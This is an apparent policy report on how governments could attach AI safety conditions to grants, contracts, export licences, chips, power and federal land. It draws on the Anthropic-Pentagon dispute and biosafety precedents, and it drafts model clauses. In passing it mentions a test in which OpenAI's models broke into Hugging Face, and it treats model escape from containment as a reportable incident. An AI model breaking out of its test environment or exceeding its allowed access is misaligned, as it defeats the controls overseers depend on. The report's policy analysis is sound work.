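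Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models is the closest thing to a real test of what a leading developer will give up. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic sued in March. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

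Losing the contract was a minor matter for a company of Anthropic's size, but the label was a greater threat. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). The estimate depended on how customers interpreted the label. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had said that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the law did not support this. Anthropic said the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts.

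Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the company faced serious harm, so the estimate may be high. Revenue still reached $17 billion in the third quarter, although nobody can know what it would have been without the dispute. The case suggests that a government gains much more leverage if it can reach a developer's customers as well as the developer.

LawAI describes a version of this for safety, in which the government could forbid its contractors and grant recipients from doing business with companies that don't meet the conditions. A developer that took no public money would then have to meet the conditions or lose its customers among federal contractors. LawAI calls the idea novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court.

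A government can also use its leverage to weaken safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought a model from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Some refusals are needless, and a military customer has good reason to want fewer of those. But a developer that depends on the state for income is vulnerable to further demands from the state, and policymakers should weigh this risk before deliberately making developers more dependent.

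### Permission, chips and power

Leading developers can replace public money much more easily than permission to operate. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was willing to take the Pentagon to court, but it did not risk breaking export law. It switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

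In the acceptance test, an export licence has no close substitute, and its benefit is all the revenue that depends on it. But American export rules generally don't apply to software that its maker has published for anyone to use, so they would be hard to use against a developer that releases its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for free download. An attempt to stop publication could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Courts struck down export rules for encryption software on those grounds in the 1990s.

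Chip makers depend on the same licences. In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter that immediately required a licence to sell certain chips to China and Russia. After broader controls followed in October, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit within the new limits and sold the altered versions in China. A year later the department banned those too. Nvidia complied with the rules by designing its products around them, and companies could respond to a safety condition in the same way.

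Chip makers also matter because every frontier developer needs their products. LawAI suggests that the president could in theory use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to direct scarce chips to developers that meet licensing requirements. This would give the government leverage over companies that never apply for a grant. This use of the law would be unprecedented, and no president has used its power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War.

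The Act also allows loans and subsidies, but its past awards have been small for this industry. Two awards made during the COVID-19 pandemic, for masks and vaccine supplies, were each worth less than $140 million. Support on that scale might matter to a maker of chip components, but it would make little difference to a developer with $895 billion in spending commitments.

Electricity is harder to do without. Suppose a late grid connection leaves a developer with 5% less computing power for a quarter, and its revenue falls in proportion. At Anthropic's current size, that would cost $850 million, more than four times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. A leading developer may therefore accept real restrictions from a government that can speed up a connection. But the company that applies for the connection is often the developer's landlord, and any condition binds only the landlord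 unless it is passed on to the developer.

### Which instrument reaches which developer

University laboratories depend most on public money, so grant conditions are the obvious way to influence them. Their dependence may grow as research budgets tighten. Scientific American reported that the White House expects total federal science funding to fall in 2027 while it spends $5 billion on AI for science.

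No single rule covers start-ups, because their dependence on government varies too much. A company with $10 million in revenue and a $5 million government contract would find it very hard to refuse a condition, whereas one with wealthy investors could give up the contract. Dawson and colleagues found that 87% of federal AI vendors hold only one or two contracts, so many small suppliers may also find it hard to refuse. Few of them are likely to be training frontier models, so contract terms would mostly affect how they use other companies' systems.

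Chip makers can do without most subsidies but not without export licences, so the government has strong leverage over them. However, a condition placed on chip makers would improve AI safety only if it also affected what their customers do with the chips.

Leading developers depend on public money less than other developers do, but they are among the most dependent on government permission to operate. If a country accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, leaving it would cost the company $1.7 billion a quarter, more than eight times the largest possible payment under the Pentagon contract. Governments that set terms for selling in a large market can therefore require precautions that no existing grant or contract could buy. Export licences give governments similar leverage where they apply. Control over electricity and permits gives them less, because a developer may find another site.

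Governments could strengthen the weaker instruments by combining them. The AI Now Institute's *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public* calls on Congress to attach enforceable conditions to all federal investment in AI companies. A developer that refused the conditions would then risk losing every form of support instead of one contract. Losing money alone would still be a small loss for the largest companies, so the support would need to include things they cannot readily buy elsewhere, such as a fast grid connection.

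## Attaching safety conditions to research grants

Research grants give a government most of its leverage over university laboratories, and governments have used them to enforce safety rules for longer in biology than in any other field. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has set safety rules for genetic research through its grants since 1976. More recently, the White House has used grant terms to stop some experiments on pathogens and to control where scientists buy synthetic DNA.

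### How NIH came to regulate laboratories

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was about to put genes from a virus that causes cancer in monkeys into a bacterium. Nobody knew what such a bacterium might do to people if it escaped, so Berg paused the experiment. In 1975 more than 100 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on precautions. An NIH committee adopted these as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and the agency issued the full NIH Guidelines sixteen months later.

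Bloomfield points out in *The Republic of Science Grants* that Congress never told NIH to do this. The agency has no general power to regulate laboratories. It made the rules a condition of its grants, which was much faster than waiting for a law or going through the formal procedure for federal regulations.

Under the Guidelines, scientists first classify their own experiments by risk, and riskier experiments need stronger containment. Each institution must have a biosafety committee to review the work and check that the staff, procedures and premises are adequate. The most dangerous experiments, such as giving a virus resistance to drugs, also need NIH's approval before they start. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH's *4.1.27 Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* allows the agency to suspend or end the institution's awards for genetic research, or to require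 advance NIH approval for any or all of its genetic projects.

Bloomfield attributes NIH's influence to funding, data and prestige. NIH funds more than 80% of basic biology laboratories in the United States. It also holds genetic data from five million people, and researchers must accept its terms on privacy, security and use to see most of it. Because of NIH's prestige, its safety rules have spread well beyond its grantees. Private companies sought its approval for genetic experiments, local governments wrote the Guidelines into law, and federal rules for the most dangerous pathogens now refer to them.

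In Bloomfield's account, NIH has technical expertise, flexibility and the respect of scientists, but its closeness to them makes it a poor enforcer. Donald Fredrickson, its director in the late 1970s, called biologists his "scientific constituents". NIH very rarely visits laboratories to check on biosafety, and it leaves most of the work to committees that the institutions appoint. Bloomfield thinks the agency writes good rules for research but is slow to notice when scientists have too much freedom. Where a mistake could be disastrous, Bloomfield would give oversight to an agency more willing to punish.

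Local committees can still change what scientists do. NIH created a similar system of review boards for research on human subjects, and Bloomfield cites a RAND survey of how grantees responded to it. More than 70% had changed their most recent study after a board reviewed it. Most often they changed how they obtained consent, but 12% of the changes affected the scientific design. Almost one in five researchers had dropped or avoided a project because it would have to be reviewed. These figures don't show whether the abandoned projects were dangerous or whether somebody else carried them out.

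The Guidelines also helped prevent stronger rules. When members of Congress proposed laws on genetic engineering in the 1970s, Fredrickson rallied scientists against them, and the bills failed. People who see a funding condition as a first step towards a law can expect opponents to cite it as a reason not to pass one.

### Projects, institutions or suppliers

A condition that binds only the funded project is fairly easy to avoid. A laboratory can do the restricted work with private money, as some stem-cell researchers did after the federal government limited funding for their field in 2001.

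NIH's rules are harder to avoid because they apply to the whole institution. If a company pays a University of Oregon biologist to modify a virus, the biologist must follow NIH's rules even if the project has no federal money, because other laboratories at the university receive NIH money for genetic research. NIH tells researchers that they must comply "even if their own projects are not funded by NIH". Under the university's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), every lead researcher is responsible for their own laboratory's compliance, and anyone unsure how to classify an experiment should register it with the biosafety committee.

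If those other laboratories hold $20 million in NIH grants, a breach in the company's project would put 40 times the project's value at risk. The university therefore has a strong reason to enforce the rules on work that NIH does not fund. According to older training slides from the University of Oregon, the rules apply to an institution that receives "any support" from NIH for this kind of research, so one small grant is enough. NIH money for unrelated subjects does not count, and a company that takes no NIH money is not covered.

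A grant condition can affect companies that receive no grants by restricting which suppliers grantees can use. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers, and a skilled person might assemble a dangerous virus from it. From 2010 the US government encouraged suppliers to screen their orders but did not require it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set a funding condition under which grantees would have to buy only from suppliers that screened. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that in 2025 a presidential order on biological research told agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left screening in doubt.

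According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a White House policy issued on November 5, 2026, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences. The requirements will be phased in over 340 days, so all of them should apply by mid-October 2027.

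Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Other biosecurity experts welcomed it but saw gaps. Suppliers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, so Kevin Esvelt of MIT fears that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them together. The policy does not cover machines that laboratories already own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to make the system work without enough extra money.

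Customers without federal funding are not covered either. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen everyone, which some may find simpler than running two ordering systems. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American requirements could spread abroad in a similar way, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* instead calls on Congress to pass a law extending screening to customers without federal funding.

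### Review, reports and penalties

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, often to learn how it might become more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" research of this kind. The detailed rules, issued on July 20, 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, list seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Federal money may not support research that seeks or is substantially likely to produce one of these outcomes if the research could also seriously harm society. Research with a smaller chance of producing one needs outside review first.

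Review begins with the lead researcher, who must declare in writing whether the project falls into either group. If it might, a committee at the institution assesses the risks and benefits and helps write a safety plan. A single national body of officials and outside experts then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Each year this body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that no review is needed. Without these audits, a researcher could avoid review by declaring it unnecessary.

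A researcher whose work unexpectedly moves into the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions must also report similar research they do with private money. The policy does not ban that research, and the government says it needs further legislation to ban it.

The penalties are much heavier than in NIH's older system. An offender can immediately lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, and agencies may also hold the employer responsible. Recipients also have to accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The word comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money can owe three times the government's loss.

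Officials may hesitate to cut off a whole university for one person's misconduct. NIH has used a narrower penalty for harassment in laboratories. By Bloomfield's count, it has looked into more than 1,000 allegations of harassment or discrimination since 2018 and removed about 170 lead researchers from grants. A safety condition could include both penalties, with funding cut off only for institutions that ignore or conceal a breach.

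Even some scientists who want strict oversight dislike the wording of the gain-of-function policy. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter rules, as warning that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Researchers find it hard to tell in advance whether an experiment counts as dangerous. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the ASM, a society of microbiologists, said in a public statement that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

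Forty projects that NIH suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions and have until January 16, 2027 to add the new terms to grants and contracts. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

### What AI grants require now

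The gain-of-function policy largely exempts computational work. A university may need outside review to alter a virus in the laboratory, but it doesn't need that review to train an AI model to design the alteration unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

Grants for AI itself rarely have safety terms. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) examined notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs), the documents in which American agencies announce grants and set out their terms. They collected 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024, leaving out defence and intelligence agencies, and searched them for keywords such as "machine learning". After reading the matches, they found 407 notices that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it. Only nine of these, about 2%, had criteria or restrictions specific to AI.

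Those nine had little to do with severe risks. The Department of Energy wanted applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials. A 2018 programme on human trafficking came closest to a safety test, requiring grantees to hand over AI prototypes for outside auditing.

The study leaves out notices from NIH and the National Science Foundation, which publish them elsewhere, so it can't show how often grants for basic AI research carry safety terms. But no government-wide rule required such terms. The Biden administration exempted grants from its main rules on AI risk, even though it was using grant terms for biosecurity under the same presidential order. The Trump administration's replacement rules don't cover grants either.

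Bateyko and Levy also show that the timing of a condition matters, because agencies can rarely add one once funding has begun. In 2023 the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for security cameras in public housing to reduce crime. Some housing officials used them with facial recognition to track tenants and find lease violations that would justify evictions. The department could not stop them because the grant did not forbid this use. The department banned automated surveillance in later grants.

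### A model clause

A clause for AI research could be modeled on the biology precedents. A high compute threshold would miss almost all university work, so the clause below applies to dangerous kinds of research instead. It binds a whole university but only the funded project at a company, since few companies would accept rules on all their work in return for a grant.

> This term covers all work at the recipient institution, whoever pays for it, in which staff train an AI model to carry out cyberattacks or help make chemical or biological weapons, or test a model for those abilities with its safeguards removed. If the recipient is a company, the term covers such work only within the funded project. Before the work begins, the lead researcher must write a safety framework that sets out the tests, the containment measures and the results that would require the work to stop. A committee of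 at least five people, two of them from outside the institution, must approve the framework. If the work trains a model for these abilities, the funding agency must also approve the framework, and must decide within 60 days. The institution must report any escape from containment within 24 hours and send the agency a list of covered work every year. The agency may audit projects that researchers have declared exempt. After a breach, the agency may stop the work and bar the responsible researcher from its grants for up to five years. If the institution knew about the breach and failed to act, the agency may suspend all its AI grants to that institution. This term does not require anyone to express or endorse an opinion about AI.

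This clause would cover a university that ran a test like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it would have covered OpenAI's own test only if that test was part of a federally funded project.

Much of the burden would fall on safety researchers, who often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. If they reacted like the scientists in the RAND survey, some would give up useful projects. Committees could reduce this loss by approving routine tests as a group, if researchers ran them in an approved sandbox.

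An agency could try to reach frontier developers by copying the DNA rule and requiring grantees to buy access to AI models only from developers whose safety frameworks had passed an outside audit. The government would need a list of approved developers and a body with the money and expertise to maintain it. Even then, the financial pressure on developers would be slight. If grantees spent $500 million a year on AI models, that would be less than 1% of Anthropic's current annual revenue.

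A funding agency's prestige might lead organizations it doesn't fund to follow its rules, as NIH's did. That seems less likely in AI, because NIH had unmatched expertise in molecular biology when it wrote the Guidelines, whereas the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them.

### Legal limits

An agency can attach conditions to grants only where Congress has authorized it to, and Congress's own power to set conditions has limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court requires a condition to be related to the purpose of the funding and clear enough for recipients to know what they are accepting. A condition also cannot make recipients do something unconstitutional.

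Congress may not use funding to put so much pressure on a state that it cannot refuse the conditions. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court stopped Congress from threatening to withhold all Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme, which covers people on low incomes. That funding made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The rule protects the independence of states, so a private university would have trouble relying on it.

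Grantees need clear notice of the conditions on their funding, which is a good reason to put an AI safety term in the funding notice and to name the activities it covers. A vaguer ban on research with "significant negative societal consequences", the wording of the gain-of-function policy, makes it easier for a grantee to argue that it could not have known what the rule meant.

Conditions on speech face a stricter test. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received money to fight HIV to have a policy opposing prostitution. The government may choose which messages to fund, but it may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. An agency could therefore require a university to test a model, but not to declare support for AI regulation.

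Rules that apply to a whole institution are legally safer when they govern conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that denied federal funding to universities if any part of them refused military recruiters equal access. The review and reporting duties in the model clause are more like that law than like the HIV pledge. A ban on publishing privately funded code would be much harder to defend.

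### Using grants against AI regulation

Whoever is in office sets the terms of grants, and can use them to discourage AI safety rules as well as support them. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order telling the Department of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny states that had them the money left over from a federal broadband programme. Congress had created the $42.45 billion programme in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it, and roughly $20 billion was likely to remain after states had paid for their networks. The order also told other agencies to consider making grants depend on a state's agreement not to pass or enforce such laws.

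States have regulated frontier developers despite the threat. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law later that month, and Illinois has since adopted one too. Other legislatures may have held back, but this would be hard to detect because legislators who fear losing money for their state may never introduce a bill.

The condition is also open to challenge under the Supreme Court's tests. Congress did not mention AI when it created the programme, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have tied broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. States can argue that they had no clear notice of the condition when they joined, and that rules for AI developers have little to do with laying cable. The administration answers that AI services depend on fast networks and that conflicting state laws would hold them back. This connection is weak, but the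 government could add that states that have not yet received the leftover money can still refuse it.

Universities have reason to distrust new grant terms. Between March and June 2025, NIH ended more than 2,500 grants worth at least $3.2 billion, and judges later ordered it to reverse some of the cuts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. A university that went through this may see a broad AI safety clause as one more way to lose its funding. It would have less to fear from a clause that listed the covered work precisely and let it appeal to someone outside the funding agency before losing any money.

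## Attaching safety conditions to government contracts

A government can refuse to buy AI from developers that take too few precautions. In the United States, a president can order agencies to do this without waiting for Congress, which makes contract conditions quicker to impose than most grant conditions.

### How a condition gets into a contract

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the president set policies for federal purchasing. Courts generally uphold an order under the Act if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to the Act's goal of economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI calls this a lenient standard and thinks an order putting safety conditions in all AI-related contracts would probably meet it. A president has less freedom with grants because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend for the general welfare.

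In 2021 President Biden used the Procurement Act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A federal appeals court held in *Georgia v. Biden* (2022) that the Act probably did not give him that power, and blocked the requirement for those who had sued. A safety condition is easier to defend under the Act if it concerns the model the government is buying. An agency that puts a model into its own systems has an obvious interest in knowing whether the model could escape control. It is harder to argue that testing a model the agency will never use makes government purchasing more efficient.

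Officials can write a president's order into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchases, which sets the clauses required in every contract of a given type. Federal contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners, for example, must include clauses on tracking and reporting ozone-depleting chemicals. LawAI suggests that a similar clause could forbid contractors to publish any sufficiently advanced AI model until reviewers had found it safe. For companies that took the contracts, this would work much like a licensing law.

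### Making safety tests a condition of sale

Before any developer had published a safety framework, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed something similar in *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*. They recommended minimum standards for frontier developers with government contracts. Developers would assess a model's risks before training and again before release, set up an internal audit team with some independence, and follow recognised cybersecurity standards. Cloud companies with government contracts would also have to meet standards for frontier models.

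Fist and colleagues expected most leading developers to comply because contracts were a "powerful incentive". That was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, when Anthropic's Pentagon contract is worth at most about 1% of the company's revenue in one quarter.

A more detailed proposal came in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked President Trump to make federal contracts depend on a safety review. CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, would develop the tests. To be eligible, a developer would have to complete them before releasing a model and receive "a greenlight for release".

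The review would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI would count affiliated companies together so that a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up. It preferred to define the rule by company because a threshold for individual models could soon be out of date. A model's abilities also depend on the software around it and on how much computing power it uses. The tests would begin with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. ARI suggested considering other risks, including automated AI research and high-impact internal use.

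The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) said it was unclear what law would let the president force developers to submit to vetting, and favoured a voluntary approach. Making vetting a condition of government contracts avoids much of this legal problem because developers can decline the contracts, but those that decline also avoid the vetting. ARI therefore wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to require reports on cyber and weapons risks, whether or not a developer had a contract. It also urged Trump to work with Congress to put the system into law, since the next president could easily cancel an executive order.

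ARI also recommended incident reports for both released and unreleased models, noting that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

The reviewers would have considerable power over companies that sell to the government, so ARI proposed rules on conflicts of interest. An agency's reviewers would have to step aside if the agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Pentagon staff could not currently review Claude under this rule.

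In August, White House officials said that federal security reviews would cover only closed models for now (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). If contracts required passing such a review, agencies would have to exempt open models or stop buying products that use them.

### What the government's AI clause requires

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government can use, issued its own AI clause at the end of September 2026. It used a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

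Most of the clause is about protecting government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product with a language model as a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours and pass most of the requirements on to subcontractors that develop or run the model and handle government data.

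The clause also covers how models behave, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The government may test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time. Contractors must tell the government within seven days if they make a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

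This last duty comes closest to a condition on severe risks. A developer would have to tell an agency if a model the agency used had lost a safeguard, but a developer that never added the safeguard would have nothing to report. None of these duties requires a developer to have a safety framework, to test whether its models can help someone build a weapon, or to take any precautions with an unreleased model.

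GSA received more than 75 comments on an earlier draft. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that publishers of open models often have no relationship with the government and could not take on the duties, so the rule would exclude their models. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

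GSA largely accepted this argument. In the final version, contractors only have to pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause also generally excludes AI that contractors use internally.

Tying duties to the handling of government data is sensible for protecting that data. For severe risks, the duties need to fall on the model's developer, who decides how to train and test it. If a contractor runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and so may have no duties under GSA's clause. The clause is therefore a poor template for a safety condition, though it shows that the government can quickly put detailed AI terms into contracts.

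Other critics worried about political misuse. The June draft referred to "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 presidential order, and barred developers from building in "partisan or ideological judgments". GSA removed most of this language. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026).

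Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected to tests for "unsolicited ideological content" because officials could decide what counts as ideological and reject a company on that basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left officials less room to do this than the earlier drafts had, but still left some. A contract that required a model to be "safe" without naming the tests would give officials the same freedom.

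### When the government wants fewer restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests whether a government can use its buying power to loosen a developer's safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

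In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data. In January 2026 Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

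On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the first law allowed. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

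On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to stop it from working as intended. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held good intentions to be irrelevant. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

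Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a company that openly restricts how customers use its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

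Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's needs during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. A developer may therefore lose defence business long before it wins such a case.

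The Pentagon got Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions, but even a severe threat did not get it to give up the last two. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns, so a developer that holds out may lose the work to a competitor.

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, but the appeals court's reasoning could also affect safety frameworks. For example, a developer might find that its model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks and retrain it to refuse. If a military customer wanted that ability, the developer's good motive would not necessarily protect it from exclusion. A contract that requires a safety framework should therefore bar the agency from penalising the developer for following the framework.

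### Extending conditions through contractors

The government could reach developers that sell only to private customers by telling its contractors which AI companies they may deal with. If 5% of Anthropic's revenue came from federal contractors, barring them from dealing with the company would put about $3.4 billion a year at risk, based on its third-quarter revenue rate. That is 17 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

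In February, Hegseth told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The California court called this a "secondary boycott" and held that he had no authority to impose it. The Washington court's ruling supports a narrower restriction, on AI that contractors use in the Pentagon's own systems.

LawAI had predicted that such a broad clause would probably survive in court. The California ruling suggests that judges will look closely at any attempt to control contractors' private business, but it doesn't settle whether the clause would survive, because Hegseth relied on a supply-chain law instead of the Procurement Act. A law from Congress would be safer. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 already bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even if they use it only for private customers.

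Contractors would also need to know which models are inside the products they buy. Palantir's objection to GSA's draft shows that they may strongly resist taking responsibility for another company's AI. If the government kept a list of approved developers, contractors would not have to judge safety frameworks themselves. The clause would also have to restrict the use of a model, since a contractor can download an open model without doing business with its developer.

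Removing a developer from the list could disrupt the government as well. In March the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. If many agencies and contractors rely on the same developer, officials may hesitate to exclude it even after a serious breach. They could reduce this problem by requiring contractors to be able to switch models.

A narrow clause could deal with several of these risks:

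> In work under this contract, the contractor may use an AI model from a large developer only if the developer is on the government's approved list. A large developer is one that spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year or earns at least $500 million a year from AI. To join the list, a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal and released models, and let CAISI test new models for cyber and weapons abilities before release. It must report any model's escape from a test environment within 72 hours and any weakening of a released model's safeguards within seven days. The government may not remove a developer for its public statements, for refusing a contract or for following its framework. The government must give a developer notice and a chance to respond before removing it. After a removal, the contractor has 180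 days to replace the developer's models. This clause does not restrict the contractor's other business with the developer.

The duty to cover internal models would be the hardest part to defend under the Procurement Act, because the government has not bought those models. Drawing on the appeals court's reasoning, the government could argue that if agencies need each new version of a model and the developer shapes its behaviour in training, then how the developer handles unreleased models affects what the government will buy next.

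## Attaching safety conditions to computing power, land and energy

A developer that does not need government contracts may still want federal land, where it might get power and permits sooner than elsewhere. For six months in 2025, the US government planned to lease sites for AI data centres on terms that included testing the models trained there. It still offers the land but has dropped the planned testing terms.

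### Leases with testing attached

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, 2025, days before he left office. The order required the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each, where companies would pay market rent and build frontier data centres at their own expense, aiming to run them at full capacity by the end of 2027.

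Each company that owned or operated a data centre would have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, to cooperate on research and evaluations of the models housed there. It would also have to follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the protection of model weights. It would have to report its investors, limit the role of any that officials considered a security risk, and take part in regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. Bidders had to describe the training they planned, and officials would consider their safety and security measures when choosing winners.

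The testing term would have covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", including internal models that rules about release miss. But the order did not say what a developer had to do if a test found a dangerous ability, and agreeing to cooperate on evaluations would not by itself have required a developer to stop training.

The order also let one company own a data centre and another operate it, and required those two companies to sign the agreement. If a developer only rented computing power there, they would be signing an agreement about models they did not control. A lease can solve this by requiring them to rent computing power only to developers that accept the same terms.

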